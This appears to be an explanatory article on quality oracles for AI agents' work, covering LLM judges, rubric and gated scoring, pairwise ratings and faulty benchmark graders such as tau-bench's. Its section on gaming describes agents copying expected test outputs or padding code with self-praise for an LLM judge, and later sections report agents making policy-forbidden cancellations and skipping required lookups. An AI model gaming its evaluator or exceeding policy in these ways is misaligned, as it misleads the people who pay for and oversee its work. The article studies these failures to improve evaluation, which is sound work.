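# Quality oracles for AI agents' work: scoring, gaming and capture

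## What a quality oracle is and what depends on it

A quality oracle is the procedure, program, model or person that judges an AI agent's work and whose verdict others act on as if it were the work's true quality. An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. For an agent that writes software, the oracle may be a suite of tests. For one that changes airline bookings, it may be a check on the final state of a database. In other cases it is a second language model, a panel of people, or the buyer.

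The name for this role varies. Mercor (2026), a company that evaluates business agents, uses "verifier" for an isolated program or agent that inspects a run, returns a score between 0 and 1 and explains the score. Benchmark designers usually say "reward function", and blockchain developers say "evaluator" or "validator".

### Quality, evidence and score

Suppose a small importer posts a $500 job on an online marketplace for a program that reads suppliers' invoices and enters them in the company's accounts. Nobody at the importer can read code. One hundred agents each submit a program. A single oracle scores every submission from 0 to 100, and the marketplace pays the agent with the highest score.

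The *true quality* of a submission is how well it serves the person who asked for it, whether or not anyone can measure that. Here it depends on whether next year's invoices go into the right accounts, including credit notes, invoices in Polish and upside-down scans. Most of those invoices do not exist yet when the oracle picks a winner.

The oracle's input is called *evidence*. Here it consists of the program, its output on some sample invoices, and perhaps the *transcript*, which is the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and messages during the task. Software called the *harness* runs the agent, collects this evidence and calls the oracle, which turns the evidence into a *score*. An oracle that is a language model is called an *LLM judge*, and it usually uses a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points or pass conditions.

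Both steps lose information. A program that handles everything a little clumsily can score 91, and so can one that handles the samples perfectly but will crash on the first credit note. The marketplace has only the scores, which don't show this difference.

### Two older kinds of oracle

The term "oracle" comes from software testing. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace "test oracle" to work that William Howden published in 1978. A test runs a program on an input, and an oracle determines whether the output is right. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, give the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, it returns false. To confirm that answer, the oracle needs the rule that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. That rule is easy to look up, but for most real programs nobody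 knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. Testers call this the oracle problem.

Software testers can partly check a program without knowing the correct output. They can run two programs that should agree and treat any difference as a possible bug, or they can check a condition that every correct output meets, such as that every leap year is divisible by 4. These checks catch only some wrong answers. A function that wrongly called 1900 a leap year would pass the divisibility check.

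Barr and colleagues give the two kinds of mistake a precise form. Let *D* be the oracle, which maps a run *a* of the program to true or false, and let *G* be the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. Then:

- *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), so that whatever it accepts really is right.
- *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*), so that it accepts everything that is right.

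In the marketplace, *G* would be a verdict on true quality. Bad work that the oracle accepts is a *false pass* and violates soundness; good work that it rejects is a *false fail* and violates completeness. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since an oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, but test oracles cannot in general have both. Because *G* is unavailable in all but trivial cases, anyone measuring an oracle's error rate has to estimate it with another, hopefully better, oracle. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* accordingly treats oracles as heuristics, useful tools that sometimes point to the wrong decision.

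Language models have made oracles much easier to get, because a model can write the checks or judge the output directly. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of such oracles and examined what could justify each oracle's verdict: a written specification, another program, criteria that a person supplied, or only what the model absorbed in training. Just over half of the studies reached a verdict without any specification. The label "LLM judge" therefore describes how a verdict was reached, but not why anyone should believe it. If a judge gives the importer's winner full marks for "correct treatment of credit notes", the marks don't show whether it applied the company's accounting rules or a general impression of bookkeeping.

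Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare agents, have the same difficulty in a less visible form. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) points out that a benchmark score is software output like any other, but benchmark users treat the reward function as the definition of success. Nobody tests that function, although every run uses it. In one case Chen examined, a fault between the oracle and the harness changed which agent scored highest.

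A blockchain oracle instead supplies outside data to a smart contract. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and a smart contract is a program on that ledger that moves money automatically when certain conditions hold. The contract has access only to data already on the ledger. In an example from Ethereum, a blockchain project, Alice bets 20 ETH (its currency) on who will be the next US president, and an oracle has to supply the election result before the contract can pay out. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) describes this reliance on an oracle as a contradiction, because the ledger exists so that strangers can deal without trusting an intermediary, and the oracle brings one back. Cryptography lets the computers that run the chain check who signed the incoming data, as *An Extended Pattern Collection for Blockchain-based Applications*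 (2025) explains, but not whether the data are correct.

When agents work for pay, the outside fact is that the work is done, and done well. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, calls this "The Oracle Problem 2.0". If an agent claims to have delivered a parcel or serviced a sensor network, who attests to it? The attesting party may itself be an automated system that nobody can take to court. A quality oracle in such a market is an oracle in both senses, since it judges the work and its judgment is also the fact that releases the money. (An "Oracle AI" is something else: a confined system that only answers questions, of the kind that Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, try to make safe.)

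### What a score decides

The most direct use of a quality oracle is to decide payment. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for Ethereum, defines a hiring contract with just three roles. A client locks the payment in the contract, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator either marks the job complete, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client. Once the work is submitted, only the evaluator can make that choice. The client cannot take the money back, which protects a provider who has already started. The evaluator can be the client, a third party or another program. In Chainlink's *NeuroCart*, a hackathon prototype, Anthropic's model Claude acts as the evaluator and scores each job from 0 to 100 before the marketplace releases payment.

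Scores also affect which agent gets the next job. *MarketBench* (2026), which evaluates agents as bidders for work, argues that a market should weigh bids by quality, so that a cheap but unreliable agent does not win on price alone. *Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes ranking agents from their users' reports, which cover how many calls each user made, how many succeeded, and running totals for quality, delay, cost and risk. For consumers, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)*, a project with Consumer Reports, aims to test agents' loyalty to their users, using a language model as the judge.

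An agent's *reputation record* is its stored history of scores or ratings. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed public registries for these records, one for clients' feedback and another for validators who check the work independently and return a number from 0 to 100. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the system on three blockchains up to May 2026 and counted over 150,000 feedback records and more than 170,000 registered agents, though most of the registrations were placeholders. The registry for independent checks was not yet live on any of the three, so the system offered buyers only client feedback. Some of that feedback could have come from *Sybil identities*, which are many accounts that one party runs while pretending they are independent.

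Training also depends on quality oracles. In reinforcement learning, a developer runs a model on many tasks, scores each attempt and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is the reward, and training can turn the oracle's mistakes into the model's habits. One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs for an Oracle AI relies on such a quality oracle. An automated checker occasionally withholds an answer from human readers, later compares it with what happened, and rewards the AI according to the answer's accuracy. They stress that the quality of the answers people do read depends on how well the reward is calibrated for the answers nobody reads.

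The same score can serve several of these uses. Crapis and colleagues recommend that a completed job count in favour of the provider's reputation, and they allow contracts that refuse providers below a reputation threshold. Mercor offers the same verifier for grading live work, testing new versions, comparing models and holding back poor output at run time. In the importer's marketplace, one undeserved score of 96 earns the wrong agent $500, improves its record and helps it win next month's jobs. If the agent's developer trains on winning entries, the score also affects the agent's next version.

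### Why the buyer does not simply check

The importer cannot inspect the programs itself instead of relying on the scores, because it cannot read code, which is why it posted the job. Economists use the term credence goods for purchases like this, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after paying, as with many car repairs. Some work avoids this problem because it is far easier to check than to do. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to a third, however long it took to find them. Checking an invoice program, a legal memo or a market forecast is not so much easier than producing it.

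A buyer who can't judge the work can hire an expert, but the expert may cost more than the job. If a programmer charges $60 an hour and needs half an hour per submission, checking a hundred submissions takes 50 hours and costs $3,000, six times the price of the job. Software testers faced this problem long before AI agents, and Barr and colleagues discuss it as the human oracle cost problem. It is more extreme with Xu's figures, in which an agent might pay $0.001 for a single answer from a model. At $60 an hour, one second of human attention costs nearly seventeen times as much.

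Speed is another obstacle. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect autonomous systems to make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for human oversight in real time. People can still run an *audit*, a second, more careful check of a sample of work the oracle has already scored, but most jobs will receive only the oracle's first score.

### Four ways to pick the wrong winner

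Suppose the marketplace pays agent 37, and the importer discovers in March that the agent's program is bad. Several different things could have led to this.

The false pass may have been an honest error. If all the sample invoices were in euros, the oracle had no evidence that the program misreads every other currency. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system that AI wrote, describes a small real case in which one test kept passing while multiplication was broken, because the test wrote and read its data with the same wrong formula. *TinyMonOS* rates a false pass as the most dangerous output an oracle can produce, because the agent trusts it.

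Agent 37 may instead have gamed the oracle. *Gaming* means raising the score without raising true quality; in machine learning it is usually called reward hacking. The agent might have found the expected outputs on the test machine and had its program copy them, or filled the code with comments about its own thoroughness for the LLM judge to read. Training on scores can favour such behaviour even if no developer or model sets out to cheat. Agents can also exploit the oracle's honest errors, such as a gap in the sample invoices.

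*Oracle capture* occurs when a party with a stake in the scores gains influence over the oracle's standard, evidence, income or operators. Agent 37's owner might, for example, draft the rubric, choose the sample invoices or pay most of the oracle's fees. The term has no settled definition, but it is modelled on regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Capture differs from gaming, roughly, in that it acts on the judge rather than through the submission, though the line is blurry in places. A contributor to the forum thread on *ERC-8183* relayed an example in which the provider and the evaluator are secretly one actor with two addresses. The job completes, the provider collects the money and the client gets nothing, yet the audit trail looks normal. Encyclopedia.pub, writing about blockchain oracles in general, notes that the risk of someone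 compromising an oracle rises when the contracts are valuable and the parties can hardly verify its reports. The importer cannot verify anything, so its only protection is the modest price of the job.

Depending on a single oracle can do damage even when no verdict is wrong. The oracle is a *single point of failure*, a component whose failure makes every decision that depends on it fail. If it goes offline, the marketplace cannot choose among the hundred submissions. Under *ERC-8183*, each job has exactly one evaluator and no appeal. If that evaluator does nothing before the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the client, and a provider who delivered good work goes unpaid. Dependence also makes the other failures larger, because a blind spot, trick or bribe that affects one job can affect every job the oracle grades. This is part of the case for proposals to have graders compete in their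 own market.

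## How an oracle turns work into a score

Agent 37 submits its invoice program to the marketplace as a folder of code. Before anyone gets paid, the oracle's operator has to define the task and the standard, collect evidence, run checks on it, combine the results into one number, compare that number with a threshold and act on the verdict. A mistake at any step can send the $500 to the wrong agent.

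### Fixing the standard and collecting evidence

The instruction "Enter the invoices in the company's accounts" is too vague to score against. It leaves open which exchange rate applies to an invoice in Polish złoty, and whether the program may set doubtful cases aside for a person. The operator has to settle these points, and two reasonable operators might settle them differently. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, suggests that a task is clear enough when two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict. It also recommends preparing a reference solution, a known working answer that should pass every check. If it fails one, something is wrong with the checks.

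The agent needs to know the standard too. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that computes the right values and saves them in result.csv, but the grader looks for results.csv. The agent scores zero although it did the work. The zero is defensible if the task description specified the filename, because the agent broke an instruction, but otherwise it is a false fail.

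The harness can collect three kinds of evidence. The final output is what the agent hands over, in this case the program. The final state is what has changed in the world or in a test copy of it, such as the entries in a trial ledger after the program has processed 200 sample invoices. The transcript can show, for instance, whether the agent opened the file with the expected answers. These can contradict each other. In Anthropic's example, an agent announces in its last message that a flight is booked, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. An oracle that checks only the message would pass the agent even if there were no reservation.

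### What each kind of check can see

An executable test runs the work and compares the result with an expected one. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from bug reports in popular Python projects, accepts a repair only if the tests that failed before now pass and the tests that passed before still do. Such checks run quickly, cost little and normally give the same answer every time. But they cover only the inputs somebody thought to include, and a correct result can come from a faulty method. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on business planning problems, such as scheduling a factory. The paper points out that an agent can reach a reasonable total cost with a wrong mathematical model that happens to produce a workable plan. A check on the total would accept the plan, but the model might fail as soon as the orders change. The benchmark therefore also checks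 whether the agent's code matches its stated model and whether its report matches the code.

Comparison with a reference state suits agents whose job is to change something rather than to write something. *τ-bench* (2024) simulates customer service at a shop and an airline, with one language model playing the customer. Its reward is

*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output),

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database is identical to the reference, and the second only if the agent told the customer everything the task required. The successor benchmark, which Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, introduced, has more checks to choose from. Task authors can require particular conditions in the final state (the customer's phone has service again), statements about the conversation in plain language, or the presence of each expected action in the record. They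 choose a subset for each task.

Checking the final state lets an agent reach the right result by any route. Anthropic recommends this over checking for a fixed sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. But somebody must work out the right result for every task in advance, and if that reference is wrong, the check rejects correct answers. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the check failed it because it searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another task, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human colleague without returning anything. It passed because the checks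 did not require a return and expected the database to be unchanged.

When experts reviewed 496 tasks from four benchmarks, Vaghasiya and colleagues found 92 wrong verdicts (18.5%), including those two. The error rate was lower on τ²-bench's retail tasks, at 11 of 112 (9.8%), and eight of those errors were false fails.

An LLM judge with a rubric can assess qualities that no program can test. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), agents carry out physics research and write a paper on it. Programs check whether the results are correct. A separate reviewer agent then grades the paper and the transcript against a rubric, which includes how well the research agent conducted and communicated its work. Both kinds of grading are necessary because an agent can pass every programmed check and still submit a paper whose claims lack support.

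A judge model has only the information its operator puts in the prompt, and it may mistake the agent's description of the work for the work itself. Its verdicts can also vary. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent 23 times on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, which relies on an LLM judge, and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of that spread came from the agent, which behaved differently between runs. But the scoring program also has a model write new criteria for each task on every run, so the same work could pass on one run and fail on another. Anthropic advises using a separate judge for each quality, letting a judge answer "Unknown", and comparing its grades with those of human experts. Some designers give the judge's verdicts little weight in the score. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, the criteria that a language model judges carry 0.85% of the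 total weight.

Developers usually calibrate other checks against human review, which is slow. The three experts in Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit needed 89 hours in total, or about 10.8 minutes per task. Reviewers also disagree, sometimes a lot, so a single expert's verdict is less reliable than it might seem.

### Ratings from pairwise wins

A person or an LLM judge can also compare two submissions and pick the better one. This is often easier than deciding whether one of them deserves 83 points or 86. The comparisons produce a list of wins and losses, which the operator still has to turn into scores.

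The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual method in 1952. Each submission *i* has a positive strength *p*ᵢ, and the probability that it wins against submission *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

The operator chooses the strengths that make the observed results most probable. These strengths maximise the sum of *n*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)) over all ordered pairs, where *p*ᵢ is the strength of *i* and *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of times *i* beat *j*.

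Suppose program A beats program B in 30 of 40 comparisons, and B beats C in 24 of 36. A's odds against B are 3 to 1 and B's odds against C are 2 to 1, so the strengths are 6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The formula predicts that A would beat C in 6 of 7 comparisons, about 86%, although nobody has compared them. This saves many comparisons in the importer's marketplace, where a hundred submissions form 4,950 possible pairs.

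Bradley–Terry ratings are relative. Doubling every strength changes none of the predictions, and the best of a hundred bad submissions still ranks first, so an operator can't tell from the ratings whether any submission is good enough to use. Setting a pass mark requires including some submissions of known quality and seeing which others beat them. The model also describes each submission with a single number, so it can't represent cycles. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all by the same margin, the three get equal ratings.

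### Combining the checks

Most oracles run several checks, and the rule for combining them can matter as much as the checks. The simplest rule is a weighted rubric. Each criterion *i* gets a score *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and a weight *w*ᵢ, the weights add up to 1, and the total is

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ.

Here is how agent 37 and a competitor, agent 62, might do on a rubric for the invoice job:

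| Criterion | Weight | Agent 37 | Agent 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices go into the right accounts | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Credit notes reduce what the company owes | 0.15 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Foreign currencies and languages | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Crooked or upside-down scans | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Clear instructions for staff | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| **Weighted total** | 1.00 | **0.83** | **0.73** |

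Agent 37 wins by ten points, even though its program enters every credit note as a new bill, so the importer would pay suppliers money that the suppliers owe it. Under a weighted rubric, neat instructions and good handling of foreign invoices make up for this error.

A gated score prevents that. The operator marks some checks as essential and gives each of them a value *g* of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The score is

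*S*(gated) = *g*₁ × *g*₂ × … × *g*ₘ × *S*,

so a single failed essential check gives zero. If correct treatment of credit notes is essential, agent 37 drops from 0.83 to 0 while agent 62 stays at 0.73 and takes the $500. With a pass mark of 0.70, the weighted rubric accepts both programs and the gated score accepts only one. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, gets the same result in part of its code by another route. It subtracts 1 for every failed mandatory criterion and raises any negative total to zero.

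Gates make most sense where one failure makes the rest of the work worthless. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) includes a task in which an agent programs a machine tool to cut a part. If the simulated tool collides with something or gouges the part, the score is 0, however close the finished shape is to the reference.

The drawback of a gate is that it discards information. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, notes that a gate treats one miss the same as twenty. On hard tasks, all-or-nothing scoring can make models hard to tell apart. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, four well-known models earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so pass/fail grading would have given them all similarly low scores. Gates also magnify errors in the checks. If five essential checks each wrongly and independently fail 2% of good work, almost 10% of good submissions get zero.

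Some rules fall in between. Besides gates, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* has "blockers", which cap the score when they fail, for example at 0.60. With that cap, agent 37 would get 0.60, which is below the pass mark but above the score of a program that does nothing. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a grading tool that caps the weighted average at the lowest score on any critical check. Under this rule, agent 37 would get 0, or 0.50 if its program handled half the credit notes correctly.

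Vaghasiya and colleagues built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, around gates. Programs check the final state, and an LLM judge scores only what programs cannot check and cannot overrule a failed gate. The benchmark's verdicts matched those of human experts in 401 of 420 cases, and in the other 19 it failed work that the experts passed. The tasks differed from those in their audit, so the results are only loosely comparable with those for the other benchmarks. Still, false fails are the errors one would expect when a submission has to pass every gate.

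### The threshold and the share of bad passes

The operator sets a threshold to turn scores into decisions to accept or reject. The buyer then wants to know how many of the accepted submissions are bad, which depends on more than the oracle's error rates.

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 submissions are good. The oracle passes 90% of the good ones (360) and rejects the other 40. It also passes 20% of the 600 bad ones (120), so it gives the right verdict on 840 of the 1,000. Reporting this as 84% accuracy makes the oracle sound better than reporting that a quarter of the 480 submissions it passes are bad.

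In general, if a share *q* of the submissions is good and the oracle passes a share *a* of good work and *b* of bad work, then

share of passes that are bad = (1 − *q*)*b* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*).

The result changes with the mix of submissions, even if the oracle stays the same. If only 100 of the 1,000 are good, the same oracle passes 90 good submissions and 180 bad ones, so two thirds of its passes are bad. If 800 are good, about 5% of its passes are bad. An error rate from one marketplace is therefore a poor guide to how far buyers can trust a pass in another.

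Raising the threshold makes the oracle accept less bad work but reject more good work. With the original 400 good submissions, a stricter setting might pass 70% of good work and 5% of bad work. The oracle would then accept 280 good submissions and 30 bad ones, so only about a tenth of its passes would be bad, but it would reject 120 good submissions instead of 40. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each mistake does, and to whom. The importer loses more from a year of wrong bookkeeping than from missing one good program among many. The stricter setting is worse for agents that do good work, because more of them would go unpaid.

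The last step is to act on the verdict by paying, hiring or training. By then some of the damage may be irreversible. Refusing to pay an agent that cancelled the wrong flight does not restore the seat, so developers sometimes also check actions before they happen. The software that carries out the action often has no such check. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes an airline tool that confirms that a reservation exists and then cancels it without raising an error, even where the airline's policy forbids the cancellation.

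### Four evaluators on the same conversations

How much the choice of oracle matters is easiest to see when several of them score the same work. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, did this with τ²-bench. Two agents, based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from April 2025, worked through 50 airline and 40 retail tasks. Each agent tried every task three times under four levels of safeguards, which gave 2,160 conversations. Four evaluators then scored all of them:

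- Native scoring, the benchmark's own method, compared the final database and the required actions with the reference.
- An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the transcript without the reference or the company's policy.
- The same judge read the transcript together with the policy document.
- A "boundary evaluator", a simple rule with no language model, compared two facts: whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether a change took place. It worked from the stored record after the conversation had ended.

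Two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any evaluator's verdict, to provide a standard independent of the evaluators. They judged separately whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it complied with policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. Im also had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judge the same 120 conversations.

The table gives the results for correct handling of the task. The percentages are shares of all conversations, weighted so that the sample represents the full 2,160. The last column covers 11 conversations in which the agent made a change it should have refused.

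| Evaluator | Agreement with people | False passes | False fails | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% | 0 |
| Judge, GPT-4.1 mini | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% | 11 |
| Same judge with policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% | 11 |
| Boundary evaluator | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% | 0 |
| Judge, GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 6 |
| Same judge with policy | 58.0% | 0.0% | 42.0% | 0 |

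Almost all of the small judge's errors were passes of bad work. By the human labels, about 57% of the conversations were good and 43% bad. The judge passed about 97% of the good ones and 92% of the bad ones, so it hardly told them apart, and roughly 42% of its passes were bad. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so an operator who tested only its consistency would have found nothing wrong.

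Native scoring failed good work somewhat more often than it passed bad work, while the boundary evaluator's errors were mostly passes for bad work. The evaluator's rule checks only whether a change was made, so it accepts an expected change with the wrong contents. Human reviewers found 53 conversations in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. Native scoring failed 40 of these, and the boundary evaluator failed 24. The small judge caught between 6 and 9, depending on what Im gave it to read.

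Im's selection criteria guaranteed the boundary evaluator's perfect result on the 11 forbidden changes. Im counted a conversation among the 11 if the people judged the decision wrong and the agent had made a change where the task called for none, and the evaluator's rule flags every such change. The judges' failure on these cases is still informative, because they had the transcript, and in some versions the policy too, and most of them passed a polite conversation that ended in a forbidden cancellation.

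A better model helped, but its errors depended heavily on the prompt. Without the policy document in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol made both kinds of mistake about equally often, and it failed 11 of the 55 conversations that people had found correct in every respect. With the document, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but failed 40 of those 55 conversations. The document made this judge stricter but no better at telling good work from bad, and it made almost no difference to the weaker judge.

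On compliance with policy, none of the four main evaluators did better than a rule that always answers "compliant", which would match the human labels on 68.8% of conversations. Those labels are not very reliable either. The two people who made them, Im and a colleague, agreed on only 65% of conversations at first and 74% after meeting to clarify the criteria, compared with 84% for correct handling of the task. The study also covers only two kinds of customer service and judges from a single company, so its percentages may not apply to other settings. These limits are less likely to explain the large differences between evaluators, because all of them scored the same conversations.

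### Checks before the action

Im's study compared four levels of safeguards that run before a change takes effect. The first level had no checks. At the second, a language model compared each planned change with the policy and recorded any objection, but the change went ahead regardless. At the third, the agent had up to two chances to revise its plan, after which the last version went ahead anyway. Only the fourth level could block a change.

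Without safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations overall (19.3% for the airline and 0.8% for the shop). The full set of safeguards did not significantly reduce this rate. In the shop, where there was little to prevent, the safeguards may have done harm. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, 17 conversations passed the boundary evaluator without safeguards but failed with them, while 4 did the reverse. This difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

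The records show one way this can happen. The checking model read only a digest of the conversation, which kept the first 800 characters of each message. In one case, an agent wanted to make a legitimate change to an order, but the order's status appeared at character 950 of the shop system's reply, so the checker never saw it. The checker rejected the request five times, repeatedly objecting that nothing confirmed the status, and the system blocked the change. Im traced this fault in individual conversations and did not measure how much of the overall result it explains. A check before an action is itself an oracle and, like any other, can produce a false fail when it doesn't receive the decisive evidence.

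### Right result, skipped check

Even a perfect comparison of final states misses an agent that reaches the right result without checking the facts. For example, an airline lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking. A customer says they booked this morning, and the agent cancels without looking up the date. If the customer told the truth, the final database is correct and native scoring passes the agent.

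In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They used a tool that turns a written policy into short programs that each check whether an action is allowed. When an agent changed the database, they ran the relevant program to see what information that program needed, then searched the transcript for an earlier step where the agent had looked it up by any route. If they found none and the final state was still correct, they counted a near miss. They tested six models on a corrected version of the airline tasks, with 200 conversations each.

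Near misses made up 8% to 17% of conversations in which the agent changed the database. (Im cites this as a share of database changes, but Rabinovich and colleagues counted conversations.) GPT-5 chat had the highest rate, 17.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had 12.1%. Agents most often failed to check whether a new flight was still available before moving a customer onto it. The models that most often broke policy openly did not have the most near misses, so a low rate of visible violations is no evidence that an agent makes its checks.

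Counting individual changes gives higher figures. *PolicyGuide* (2026) looked only at conversations whose final state passed, and found that an ordinary agent had skipped a required lookup before 25.4% of its changes in the airline tasks and 47.6% in the shop tasks. Guiding the agent through the policy step by step lowered these to 15.6% and 34.7%.

Skipping a check does no harm when the customer is telling the truth, and the simulated customers in these tests mostly are. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a clinic's booking assistant that sets prices by membership level. When a patient mentions being a Gold member, almost every model they tried charges the Gold price without checking.

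## Mistakes an oracle makes when nobody is gaming it

An agent can do honest work and still get the wrong score because of an ordinary programming error in the oracle. These errors are easy to overlook because a wrong score looks like a right one. Chen traced one to the reward function of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The error had raised the success rate in Chen's own experiments by almost 29 percentage points.

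### A reward function that leaves the answer behind

The reward function builds the reference database afresh for every conversation it scores:

1. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the database as the agent left it.
2. It resets the database to its starting state.
3. It carries out the reference solution on that same database and computes a second hash.
4. It compares the two hashes, checks what the agent told the customer, and returns the verdict.

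The function never puts the agent's version back. When it finishes, the database contains the reference solution.

This fault does not affect τ-bench's own scores. The benchmark's runner uses the verdict from the first scoring, in which the function takes the agent's fingerprint before the reset. The runner does not read the database after that.

Chen's harness scored each conversation a second time, after the session had ended. The first scoring had already replaced the agent's database with the reference, so the second compared the reference with itself. Even an agent that said goodbye without changing anything passed the database check. The benchmark didn't specify who could read the database or when.

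The experiments covered 4,320 conversations on 30 shop tasks, with four agents. Chen could not rerun them because the model provider doesn't keep fixed versions, but the harness had recorded every tool call. Chen replayed these calls on a clean database, and all 33,402 tool responses matched the originals character for character. The number of conversations that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883. The success rate, which also requires giving the customer the right information, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. 1,244 successes became failures, and no failure became a success.

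| Agent | Original success | Corrected success | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 33.1 |

The correction moves DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from first place to third. Its original lead of 0.3 points was too small to be meaningful, but it now trails the new leader, Qwen3.7-Plus, by 8.8 points (95% interval 2.0 to 15.6). Qwen3.7-Plus is only 1.2 points ahead of Qwen3.8-Max, well within the uncertainty, so the corrected scores don't establish a single winner.

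Two people had already reported the function's side effects on the benchmark's public code page. In May 2026, one of them proposed a partial fix that is off by default. The other found that the function also adds the reference actions to the record of what the agent did. In a public archive of airline runs, 1,523 of 2,334 records ended with these added actions. In 58 of them, the agent had never called a tool, yet the record showed a complete reference solution.

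### Known answers

A tester can find such faults with a *known-answer control*, a piece of work for which the tester already knows the right verdict. Chen's controls include a conversation in which the agent does nothing and another in which it says the right things but makes none of the required changes. The oracle must fail both, and it must pass the reference solution and a correct answer in an accepted alternative spelling. In the importer's marketplace, the simplest control is a program that enters no invoices.

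Sometimes the correct result is to change nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Some customers in those tasks ask for things the airline's policy forbids, so the database should end up unchanged. A do-nothing agent is therefore a useful control only on tasks that require a change. For the others, the oracle needs evidence that the agent refused, such as its message to the customer.

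VLA-Arena, a public leaderboard for models that control simulated robots, penalizes them for dangerous events such as knocking things over. In *Rewarding Success as Risk*, Jiang (2026) tested the leaderboard's evaluator with a robot that never moved. The released version recorded fallen teapots in 87% of trials and fallen objects in all 1,950 trials of another group of tasks. It was comparing each object's position with a stored starting position that was wrong. In the second group, the stored height was off by about 7 cm. A later version recorded no fallen objects in the same trials.

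Many benchmark designers check only that the reference solution passes. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this misses in 142 simulated robot tasks. They had a language model compare each task's instructions with the code of its success checker, then build situations in which the two might disagree. After a visual review, they confirmed 61 defects in 49 tasks: 40 false passes and 21 false fails. One checker passes a robot that lifts a bottle 3 cm, although the instruction is to shake it. Another fails a robot that correctly picks up two bottles, because they are not at the centre of the table.

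Controls for testing an oracle should include half-finished work and unusual but valid solutions. The agent benchmark *Gaia2* (2026) produces them by altering reference solutions in ways known to preserve or destroy correctness. The reference solution itself may also be wrong. The leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known problems, including incorrect answer keys.

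Sometimes the tools that supply the evidence are at fault. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a tool in MedAgentBench, a benchmark of medical-records tasks, that reports a change it never makes. The grader accepts this report as proof and doesn't check the records for the change in any of the 150 tasks that call for one. An agent can therefore do everything correctly and pass even though the patient's record hasn't changed.

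### What scoring leaves behind

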